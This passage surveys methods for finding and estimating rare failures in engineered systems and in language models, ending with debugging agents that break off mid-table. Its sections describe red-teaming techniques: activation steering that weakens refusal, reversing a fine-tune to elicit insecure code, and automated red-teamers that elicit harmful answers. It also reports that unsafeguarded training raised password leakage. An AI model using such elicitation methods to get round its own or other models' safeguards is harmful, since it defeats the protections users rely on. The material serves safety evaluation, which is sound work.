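In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) measured what happens when a search overlooks one of several failure regions, using eleven problems with 2 to 100 parameters. Kriging is another name for Gaussian process prediction. Yeh counted a region as missed if the surrogate's estimate of its probability was wrong by more than a factor of two.

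All 198 search runs that missed a region underestimated the total failure probability. In 181 of them, the search used up its budget without meeting the stopping rule, which at least warned the user. In the other 17, the relative error estimated from the surrogate was 2% or less, so the search stopped and reported success. The reported probabilities were between 38% and 89% of the true ones. The error estimate did not reflect the missed region because it was calculated from the surrogate's own predictions, which treated that region as safe.

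On three problems with several failure regions, the search missed regions more often when it maximised its acquisition rule more thoroughly. A standard hill-climbing method restarted from many points missed a region in 59 of 60 runs, while choosing the best setting from a large random sample of ordinary settings missed regions less often. Yeh recommends such random samples as the default, but 13 of the 17 false successes came from them, so Yeh also recommends checking coverage whichever method the engineer uses.

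### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* reaches rare failures through a series of less rare events. In the drone example, the engineer could draw 1,000 settings and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among those 100 becomes a threshold that about 10% of ordinary settings fall below. She then makes small random changes to the 100 settings to generate 1,000 new ones, all below the threshold, and repeats the procedure until the threshold reaches zero. The failure probability is the product of the proportions:

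P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

If the samples at each of the five stages were independent, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total. New settings resemble the ones they were generated from, so the samples are not independent and the real number is higher, but still far below ten million.

The method needs a score that falls gradually as a failure gets closer. If the score stays high until just before failure, the early stages will discard the settings near that failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with one learned from a neural network's internal representations. On a classifier of handwritten digits, its average error in estimating the misclassification rate was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional subset simulation.

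### Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance

In an aircraft encounter, a failure can depend on a sequence of events, such as sensor errors and pilot responses. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because a search can nearly always find some failure, such as a collision that no automatic driver could avoid because an oncoming car swerved at the last moment.

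*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes tests on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search looks for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. It receives a reward for reaching one, plus the logarithm of each step's probability. These logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so a near collision that needs one 1-in-1,000 event would add −6.9 to the total reward, while one that needs three separate 1-in-50 events would add −11.7.

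The search uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more runs on the branches that have scored well, while still trying less-explored ones. At each step it picks a seed for the random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any promising point by replaying them and doesn't need to read or set the simulator's internal state.

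Lee and colleagues applied the method to encounters between two and three aircraft and reported the most likely collisions to the ACAS X developers. A variant runs two simulators side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older system, TCAS, does not. Both versions produce scenarios that engineers can study, but they don't estimate the probability of failure. That would require accounting for less likely sequences too, because a thousand of them could together pose a greater risk than the most likely one.

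### Noisy simulators and many parameters

When a simulator is noisy, the same setting may fail on one run and pass on the next, so no sharp boundary separates failing settings from passing ones. Pass/fail entropy is then a misleading guide to which setting to run next, because a setting that fails half the time still has an entropy of 1 bit after a thousand runs have established its failure rate. Expected information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the entropy due to the simulator's own noise.

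*AL-SPCE* (2025) fits a surrogate that predicts the whole distribution of results at each setting, and chooses runs where uncertainty most affects the estimated failure probability. Moss and colleagues instead leave the surrogate out of the final estimate, which they calculate by applying importance weights to the observed outcomes. They tested their method on a simulated agent with noisy sensors. The agent failed in 0.041% of ordinary runs and in about 9% of the runs the method chose.

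Extra parameters make failure regions much harder to find. If a region spans a tenth of the range of every parameter, it fills 1% of the space with two parameters but only one part in 100 trillion with 14. Evenly spread runs would almost certainly miss a region that small, so the search depends on the surrogate capturing a trend that leads to it. More runs help, but the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs.

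Choosing the next run also takes time. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) treats exploring and refining as separate objectives. It reports that selecting 200 runs took 25 to 40 minutes with most rules and three hours with the slowest. Three hours would be negligible compared with the time the spacesuit simulator needs for its runs, but a simulator that finishes in a second would complete all 200 runs in under four minutes.

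A faster, less accurate simulator can supply some of the runs. *mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) picks the next setting by how close it is to the predicted failure boundary, then uses information gain to decide which simulator to run there. This reduced computation by 24% to 48% compared with using only the more accurate simulator.

### From the simulator to the world

A failure probability from a simulator also depends on how often each setting occurs in real use. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Under that assumption, a detector that failed only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13% of approaches. If the true standard deviation were 0.6 degrees, it would fail on 0.62%, nearly five times as many. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the distribution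 from recorded flights. An engineer can correct the distribution later without running new simulations, by keeping the surrogate's predictions and recalculating how common the failing settings are.

An error in the simulator is harder to correct. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the results, but this would not check the dangerous ones. The search also could not find failures that depend on something the engineers held fixed. The runway tests varied only angle and distance, so the estimate of 0.0058 does not measure how often the detector would miss a runway in fog.

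## Finding and measuring rare failures of language models

Engineers testing a runway detector can vary a handful of parameters, whereas a language model accepts any text as input. The model also builds its answer by randomly drawing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can lead to a safe answer on one *rollout* (a complete sampled run) and a harmful answer on the next.

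A failure can be rare in two ways. Suppose models A and B each fail in one conversation in 100,000. Model A fails every time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others, so a tester has to find the unusual prompts and learns nothing by running the same prompt twice. Model B can fail on any prompt, but does so in only one rollout in 100,000, so a tester can use any prompt but nearly every answer will be safe.

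In real models, rare failures can depend on both random sampling and the wording of the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

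### Searching for prompts that fail

Monte Carlo tree search, which found near-collisions between simulated aircraft, can also look for questions that a language model gets wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start the search from questions in an existing benchmark. A second language model then writes new questions, using web search and a Python interpreter to check the correct answers. The search has two modes:

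- *Macro* looks for new topics. It groups the questions asked so far by similarity, shows the second model one example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic.
- *Micro* makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the same error recurs.

Each question becomes a node in a tree, and new questions branch off from it. To decide where to continue, ProbeLLM gives each branch v below a node u the score

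score(v) = failures(v) / tries(v) + β √(ln tries(u) / tries(v)),

where β sets how strongly the search favours branches it has seldom tried. Suppose β is 1, one branch has produced 24 failures in 40 tries, and another has produced one failure in 4. The scores are 0.91 and 1.22, so the search continues with the second branch despite its lower failure rate. This score is a heuristic. ProbeLLM doesn't calculate how much a question is expected to reveal about where the model fails, so it doesn't use expected information gain.

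After the search, ProbeLLM groups failures that share both a subject and a type of error. It then compares questions at the edge of each group with similar ones the model answered correctly, to find where the weakness ends. When the search began from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Grok-4.1-fast failed 47% of the generated questions and Llama-3.1-8B failed 86%. Because the search selected these questions, the percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

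ProbeLLM is better suited to finding common weaknesses than very rare ones. Its score favours branches where the model fails a large share of questions, and a branch where it fails one question in 1,000 would look almost the same as one with no failures. It also records one answer per question, so it would usually miss a question that the model gets wrong in one rollout in 1,000.

### Dividing rollouts among prompts

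Running every prompt many times would reveal more, but an agent can take a long time to finish a single task. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 90%, and reduces the number of rollouts needed by choosing which prompt to run next. It starts with a Beta prior on each prompt's pass rate, as *Git Bayesect* does for failure rates, and updates the distribution as results arrive.

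A prompt with posterior probability g of being above the threshold contributes g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. Before each rollout, the method calculates how much running each prompt would reduce this variance on average, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. This resembles choosing a test by expected information gain, but it measures uncertainty by variance rather than entropy and considers only uncertainty about the count.

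For example, with a uniform prior and a 90% threshold, a prompt that has passed 5 of 10 rollouts has a very uncertain pass rate, but that rate is almost certainly below 90%. Another rollout could reduce the variance of the count by at most 0.0003. A prompt that has passed all 10 rollouts has a 69% probability of being above the threshold. Another rollout of this prompt would reduce the variance by about 0.011 on average, so the method runs it instead.

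On two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), this greedy strategy needed 43–44% fewer rollouts on average than running all prompts equally often. The evaluations were small, with 15 ALFWorld tasks and 27 GAIA questions. A single run on GAIA passed 17 of the 27 questions, but after repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6.

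The method gained little on JailbreakBench, where a pass means refusing a harmful request. The threshold was a 95% pass rate, and the tested model refused nearly all the requests more often than that. Almost every prompt therefore needed many rollouts to show which side of the threshold it was on, so choosing which prompts to run could save little. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the consistently refused prompts needed only a few rollouts each, and the method saved 54–84% of rollouts.

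Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, so their method can't use a failure on one prompt to predict failures on similar ones. They also run only tens of rollouts per prompt, far too few to measure a failure that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts.

### Amplifying a failure by reversing a fine-tune

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure rare failures on a single prompt. In their main example, the model Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret strings, such as passwords. An ordinary equality test can stop at the first character that differs, so its running time may reveal how much of a guess is correct. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to write a secure comparison, which avoids this problem, and they count an ordinary equality test as a failure.

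Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one typically fails in 2,000 rollouts. By the rule of three, zero failures only shows that each failure rate is probably below 0.15%, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE) makes the failure common by reversing what the fine-tuning did. At each position in the answer, it calculates the next token's probability under the original model and under the fine-tuned one, and samples from

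p_α(token) ∝ p_original(token) × (p_original(token) / p_tuned(token))^α.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values shift the original model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so tokens that fine-tuning made less likely become more likely than in the original.

As a simplified example, suppose the whole answer depends on one choice between a secure and an insecure token. The original model picks the insecure token 0.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.01%. Each step in α then multiplies the odds of failure by about ten. The last column shows the fine-tuned model's failure rate extrapolated from each α, using the failure rate at that α and the slope of its logarithm.

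| α | Failure rate | Extrapolated rate for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (fine-tuned) | 0.01% | |
| 0 (original) | 0.1% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.0104% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.017% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50% |

The logarithm of the failure rate rises almost linearly with α at first, then flattens because the rate can't exceed 100%. At α = 3, failures are common, but the slope is so shallow that the extrapolated rate is 50 times too high. At α = 1, the extrapolation is accurate, but 1,000 rollouts would contain only about ten failures. The best place to measure is near the end of the linear part.

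### Choosing where to measure without labels

A tester could find where the straight part ends by labelling rollouts at many values of α. ALE avoids this labelling by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how much the amplified model's answers differ from the original model's. It can calculate D from the token probabilities, without knowing which answers are failures.

If amplification changed only how often the model fails, from q originally to P, the divergence would be

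D = P ln(P / q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P) / (1 − q)).

As P approaches 100%, D levels off at ln(1/q). In the simplified example, this limit is 6.9, which corresponds to the original failure rate of 0.1%. Once the tester knows q, they can solve the equation for P at every other α.

Amplification also adds to D in real answers, because it changes how the model words both failures and safe answers. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the calculated values of P only to find where the curve is straight. For the string comparison, they drew 128 unlabelled rollouts at each of several α values, and the method gave α = 4.5.

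### Estimating the rate from one batch

At α = 4.5, 1,024 rollouts produced 124 failures, a rate of 12%. To extrapolate, ALE also needs the slope of the log failure rate, and it gets this from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing answers. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average slope of the log-probabilities of the failing answers, weighted by how often each one occurs. Sampling already supplies this weighting, so

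slope = average over the failures of Σ (d(token) − average d at that position),

where d is the logarithm of p_original / p_tuned, the sum runs over the tokens in an answer, and the average at each position uses the amplified model's probabilities. The estimated failure rate at any other point β is

P(β) = P(α) × e^((β − α) × slope).

The fine-tuned model, at β = −1, is 5.5 steps from the measurement, so a slope that is too high by 0.1 would lower the estimate by 42%.

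ALE can also estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate by importance sampling, as in the spacesuit study. It uses the amplified model as the proposal and reweights the same failures. This doesn't require a straight line, but the batch must contain the kinds of failure that the fine-tuned model produces.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for complete functions. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates. Each estimate used a batch of 1,024 labelled rollouts, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Every direct count included at least five failures, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for failures too rare to count.

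ALE mainly saves labels. On the short expressions, it used 14,300 labelled rollouts and about 36,000 unlabelled ones, while a version of importance sampling that chose its measuring point with labelled trial runs used 56,100 labelled rollouts. That version was somewhat more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. A simple program labelled the short expressions automatically, so the saving would matter more if people or a large model had to do the labelling. The evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, and ALE needs the token probabilities of both the original and the fine-tuned model.

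### When the less safe model fails differently

An earlier method, *logit-path extrapolation*, measures failure rates at several points between a model and a less safe variant, then extends a straight line through them back to the model. When Reichherzer and colleagues gave this method and ALE the same number of labels, its four-point estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

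An objection to logit-path extrapolation is that the less safe variant may fail in different ways from the tested model. Suppose the tested model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 rollouts and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the variant often says "numbskull" and hardly ever says "buffoon". As the sampled model becomes more like the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating back to the tested model then gives a rate of one in a million, but its true rate of insults is eleven times that.

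This is a problem for ALE too. For three of the 12 failure rates measured on complete functions, the amplified batch contained few or none of the programs that accounted for the fine-tuned model's failures. Importance sampling underestimated the first two rates by factors of about 77 and 24, and overestimated the third by a factor of 11 because a single rare failure had a very large weight. Extrapolation did better, with estimates of 1.31, 0.12 and 0.86 times the direct counts. It can still work when the kinds of failure change if the total failure rate follows a straight line, but nothing guarantees that it will.

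Angell and colleagues have more ways to adjust their less safe model. They make it by *activation steering*, adding a fixed vector to the original model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They can also mix its token probabilities with those of the original model, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They use a labelled trial to pick the combination that should give the most stable importance weights. Very strong steering produces many harmful answers, but the original model may almost never write those answers.

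Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts, and they report estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 rollouts per request, so a failure that rare would appear only about once in those 10,000. This makes the comparison much less informative for the rarest failures than for the more common ones.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much lower probabilities, using events whose true rates they could estimate independently. They trained a copy of the model to produce an event more often, guided by a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. The training also kept the copy close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay stable. Unlike activation steering, this method doesn't require examples of the event.

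The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation for training, at estimating the probability of chosen tokens appearing in the output when that probability was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. In tests on the small model GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, typically 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but these events were much easier to define than harmful behaviour.

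### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

The methods for amplifying failures measure one prompt at a time, but a deployed model may receive billions of different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a much smaller test set to forecast how dangerous the worst of them will be. It calculates an *elicitation probability* for each prompt, which is the chance that one rollout shows the behaviour of interest. A prompt can have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if it has never produced a visible failure.

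The forecast converts each probability p into the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The magnitude of the exponent has gone from 8 to 6, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. A straight line in ψ means every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then fail in roughly one rollout in 2,400.

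When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across the settings tested, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to direct an automated red-teamer, a model that writes prompts meant to make another model fail. With a fixed amount of computation, a small model could write many prompts or a larger one could write fewer. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the worst elicitation probabilities of the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

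Most of these experiments saved computation by using the probability of one specific harmful text as the elicitation probability. This misses part of the risk, because the model could convey the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues addressed this gap by using their importance-sampling estimates instead. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions worked well.

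### Failure modes missing from the test set

All of these forecasts assume that the test set includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one query in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them. A deployment with 100,000 queries would contain about 20. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and its forecast can be far too low.

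Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such underestimates with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one test set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

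The forecast error has several sources. Random variation among the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, a curved tail can make it too high or too low, and a dangerous kind of query missing from the test set makes it too low. If scores on common queries barely predict scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can correct for the missing queries using the common ones alone.

Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model itself to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test set. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

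Training only for a better forecast would be dangerous. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by using only changes that would lower a query's risk score. It still needs examples of the rare queries during training, so it doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include.

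### How the judge's errors limit measurement

For behaviours that a simple rule can't define, the tester usually needs a *judge*, often another language model, to decide whether an output is a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is P, and the judge has a detection probability of s and a false-alarm rate of f. The share of outputs that it flags is

flagged share = sP + f(1 − P).

If the true failure rate P is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures (s) and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs (f), it flags about 101 outputs in 100,000, or about 100 times the true failure rate. Missed failures on their own would lower the estimate by only 10%, but false alarms keep it at about 1 in 1,000 or higher, however rare real failures are. More rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

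The tester could subtract the expected false alarms if she knew f accurately enough. She would need to run the judge on about a billion outputs known to be safe to reduce the standard error of f to one in a million, a tenth of the failure rate in this example. Even then, a rate measured on other prompts might not apply, because the judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others.

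False alarms still distort importance sampling, even though real failures are common in the amplified batch. In the simplified example with α = 2, each real failure has a weight of 0.0011 because it is much rarer in the fine-tuned model than in the amplified one. A safe answer has a weight of 1.10, even when it is wrongly flagged as a failure. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,024 rollouts would contain about one false alarm, which alone would raise the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.12%. Extrapolation is less sensitive in this example, because one false alarm among 93 real failures barely changes the average slope and would raise the estimate by about 9%.

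False alarms could also affect the finding that 74% of requests eventually produced a harmful answer. If a model never failed but the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would still appear to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 rollouts. The judge probably made fewer errors than that, at least for Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from that model. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of the model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors affect their estimates, and that the judge might miss harmful outputs from a capable misaligned model.

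A second check of the flagged outputs can remove most false alarms. In a million rollouts with the error rates above, people would have to read about 1,000 flagged outputs to find nine real failures. At one minute each, that would take 17 hours, while reading all million outputs would take nearly two years without breaks. They would still miss the one failure in ten that the judge didn't flag.

Even a test that runs the code can count the wrong thing. In one of ALE's tasks, the model had to write a function that safely reads a data file, and the test checked how the function handled a malicious file. Two versions of the fine-tuned model had measured failure rates near 1 in 10,000, but Reichherzer and colleagues found that every counted failure used the safe method of reading the file and failed the test because it didn't handle the resulting error properly. The direct counts covered about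 50,000 and 100,000 rollouts, so by the rule of three they show only that unsafe reading probably occurred in fewer than 6 and 3 rollouts per 100,000, respectively.

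## Debugging agents that choose their next test

Knowing how often a system fails doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. Engineers increasingly give that job to a *debugging agent*, a language model that can read code, search logs and run programs until it proposes a cause or a fix. Each step takes time and computation, so the choice of test matters. An agent that used the method from the 100-component problem would work like this:

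1. List the candidate causes and give each one a probability.
2. For every available test, predict how likely each result is under each cause.
3. Calculate each test's expected information gain and divide it by the test's cost.
4. Run the test with the highest value and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat until one cause reaches a set probability, or until no remaining test is worth its cost.

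Unlike the changes in a code history, these causes have no natural order, so the agent can't just test the middle of the list.

### A service that fails in 2% of requests

Suppose a shop's online checkout starts to fail in 2% of requests. The agent considers four causes: a timing bug in the latest release (40%), a fault in one of the 50 servers (30%), delays at an outside payment provider (20%), and malformed customer records (10%). The entropy is 1.85 bits. The agent can run three tests:

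- A log search takes 2 minutes and checks whether the failures all come from one server.
- A replay takes 10 minutes. It sends 100 recorded requests to a separate copy of the service, which runs on a healthy machine with a stand-in for the payment provider. If the release or the records are to blame, each request has a 2% chance of failing, so at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.
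- A trace takes 60 minutes. It records every step of the live requests and points to one of the four causes. It points to the right one 91% of the time and to each wrong one 3% of the time.

The table gives the probability of each result under each cause.

| Result | Timing bug | Faulty server | Payment provider | Malformed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search: failures come from one server | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
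| Replay: at least one request fails | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Trace: points to the true cause | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For the replay, the overall probability of a failure is 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.445. A result with that probability carries 0.99 bits of uncertainty, and 0.35 of them would remain even if the agent knew the cause. The expected gain is therefore 0.64 bits. The same calculation for all three tests gives:

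| Test | Expected gain | Time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | 0.55 bits | 2 min | 0.273 bits |
| Replay | 0.64 bits | 10 min | 0.064 bits |
| Trace | 1.30 bits | 60 min | 0.022 bits |

The trace is the most informative test, but the log search yields over twelve times as much information per minute, so the agent searches the logs first. If it finds failures on many servers, the probability of a faulty server falls from 30% to 4%, and the probability of the timing bug rises to 55%. Searching the same logs again would give the same result and add no information. The replay now yields 0.054 bits per minute and the trace 0.018, so the agent runs the replay next.

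Some of the replayed requests fail, which raises the probability of the timing bug to 79% and that of the malformed records to 20%. Neither quick test can distinguish these two causes, and a second replay would yield only 0.03 bits of information. The agent therefore runs the trace. If the trace points to the timing bug, the probability of that cause rises to 99%, and the agent stops.

Running the trace first would have been quicker in this case, raising the probability of the timing bug to 95% in 60 minutes instead of 72, but the agent couldn't have known this in advance. Starting with the quick tests gives it a 28% chance of stopping after 12 minutes, with the probability of the faulty server at 95%. If the agent runs each test at most once, this order takes 55 minutes on average.

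### Getting the probabilities from a language model

An engineer would have to estimate all these numbers again for every incident, but a language model can supply them. For example, a program can tell the model to suppose that one server is faulty, then ask whether the logs would show failures on a single server. The probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word become an entry in the table of likelihoods.

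BED-LLM, the method that Choudhury and colleagues tested on guessing games, obtains its probabilities in this way. On each turn it goes through these steps:

1. The model lists possible answers to the game in batches, following a prompt that asks for variety.
2. The program checks each of these hypotheses against every earlier question and reply. It discards any hypothesis under which one of the replies would have been too unlikely, and gives the rest equal probabilities.
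3. The model proposes a set of varied questions. In the guessing game, the prompt asks for ones that divide the remaining hypotheses into roughly equal groups.
4. For each question, the program reads off the probability of every possible reply under every hypothesis and puts these into the formula for expected information gain.
5. The program asks the question with the largest gain and adds the reply to the history.

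The program has the model predict a reply from a hypothesis. There are only a few possible replies, so their entropy is easy to calculate, whereas the list of possible hypotheses is open-ended. Having GPT-4o predict a hypothesis from a reply instead reduced its success rate on animals from 93% to 70%.

The table shows how often GPT-4o guessed the answer within 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category. Each middle row shows the result of changing one part of the method.

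| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks whatever it likes | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picks the best of BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM choosing the question with the least predictable reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Removing the check did the most damage on animals and things. Without it, the model often proposed hypotheses that contradicted what it had already learned, and it became confident too early. The second row shows that the agent also needs a good way to choose among candidate questions. The model chose much less well than the formula did, even though the formula's probabilities came from the same model.

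### Training a model to ask informative questions

BED-LLM repeats its calculation on every turn. With 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, it needs up to 225 sets of reply probabilities before asking each question. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) moves this computation into training. Its method, ASIG, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to ask good questions directly.

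During training, the model plays the next few turns of a game several times from the same point. Each time, it earns a reward for the expected information gain of its first question and another if it guesses the answer within three questions. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. At first the model rarely made specific guesses, so the researchers left out the information reward for the first half of training.

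The researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 targets and tested them on animals and plants, two categories kept out of the training set. ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger model's by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. It ran 25 to 36 times faster than the researchers' own version of BED-LLM. ASIG beat that version on animals with both models, but BED-LLM did better on plants. On animals, BED-LLM made the larger model worse, which never happened in the original study. The gain from the formula may therefore depend on the model and on details of the program.

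Hartmann and colleagues also tested the trained models on MediQ, a simulated medical consultation in which the model questions a patient before choosing a diagnosis. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. So there is little evidence yet that a model trained on guessing games would ask better questions about a failing service.

To handle intermittent faults, both methods would have to keep a weight for each cause instead of discarding causes after a single result. The settings that Hartmann and colleagues took from BED-LLM discard a hypothesis if it gives any earlier reply a probability below 0.2. In the checkout example, the log search has a 10% chance of finding no pattern even if one server is faulty. If it finds none, the filter would rule out the faulty server for good, while Bayes' rule would leave it at 4%. A clean replay, which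 has a 13% probability under the timing bug, would rule out that cause too. Bisection also discards the true cause after a false pass.

### Choosing experiments in biology

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applies information gain to real scientific evidence. The domain is biology, but the task is similar in form to debugging. A model has to judge a hypothesis, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells, and it can reveal the results of related experiments one at a time.

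The researchers trained a model called Ibis0 to give accurate probabilities for such hypotheses. To estimate how useful an experiment would be, they used a second trained model to generate two hypothetical results, one that supported the claim the experiment tests and one that didn't. Ibis0 then gave a probability for the main hypothesis after each result. The program averaged the entropies of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each kind of result was, and subtracted the average from the entropy of Ibis0's current probability.

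In 1,536 test cases with 16 experiments each, the first experiment chosen by this calculation yielded an average of 0.155 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. The best result from simply asking a model to pick an experiment was 0.062 bits, so the calculation yielded about 2.5 times as much information. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it picked an experiment without the calculation. This agrees with the BED-LLM results, where the same model also did better with the formula than by its own judgement.

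A version of Ibis0 scored the information gained, so this measure may favour experiments that Ibis0 expected to be informative. When Igoe and colleagues instead tracked the probability given to the correct conclusion, their method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 choosing its own experiments. In one of the three areas of biology, the method was level with the best prompted models even on information gained. The study also assumed that all experiments require the same resources, so it doesn't test the trade-off that decided the order of tests in the checkout example.

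### How coding agents look for faults

Most coding agents choose their next step by the model's own judgement. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes CogniGent, which comes closer to the loop than most. For each suspicious piece of code, CogniGent writes a hypothesis about the cause and gives the hypothesis a confidence score between 0 and 1. A separate agent investigates each hypothesis of medium or high confidence by reading the code and following function calls that seem relevant to the reported symptoms. Another agent then weighs the evidence and ranks the suspicious pieces of code.

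CogniGent improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 23% to 39% over earlier methods on 591 bug reports. Its investigating agents decide which calls to follow by reasoning about relevance, not by calculating what each one would reveal. They only read code, so they don't have to deal with tests that pass even though the fault is there.

Running a program could reveal more than reading it. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put 610 single-line faults into short Python programs. They also rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the originals. Three models then had to find the faulty line from the code alone, with optional tools for running and stepping through the program, or with the same tools and an instruction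 to use them. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per attempt on the rewritten programs.

| Model | Code alone | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
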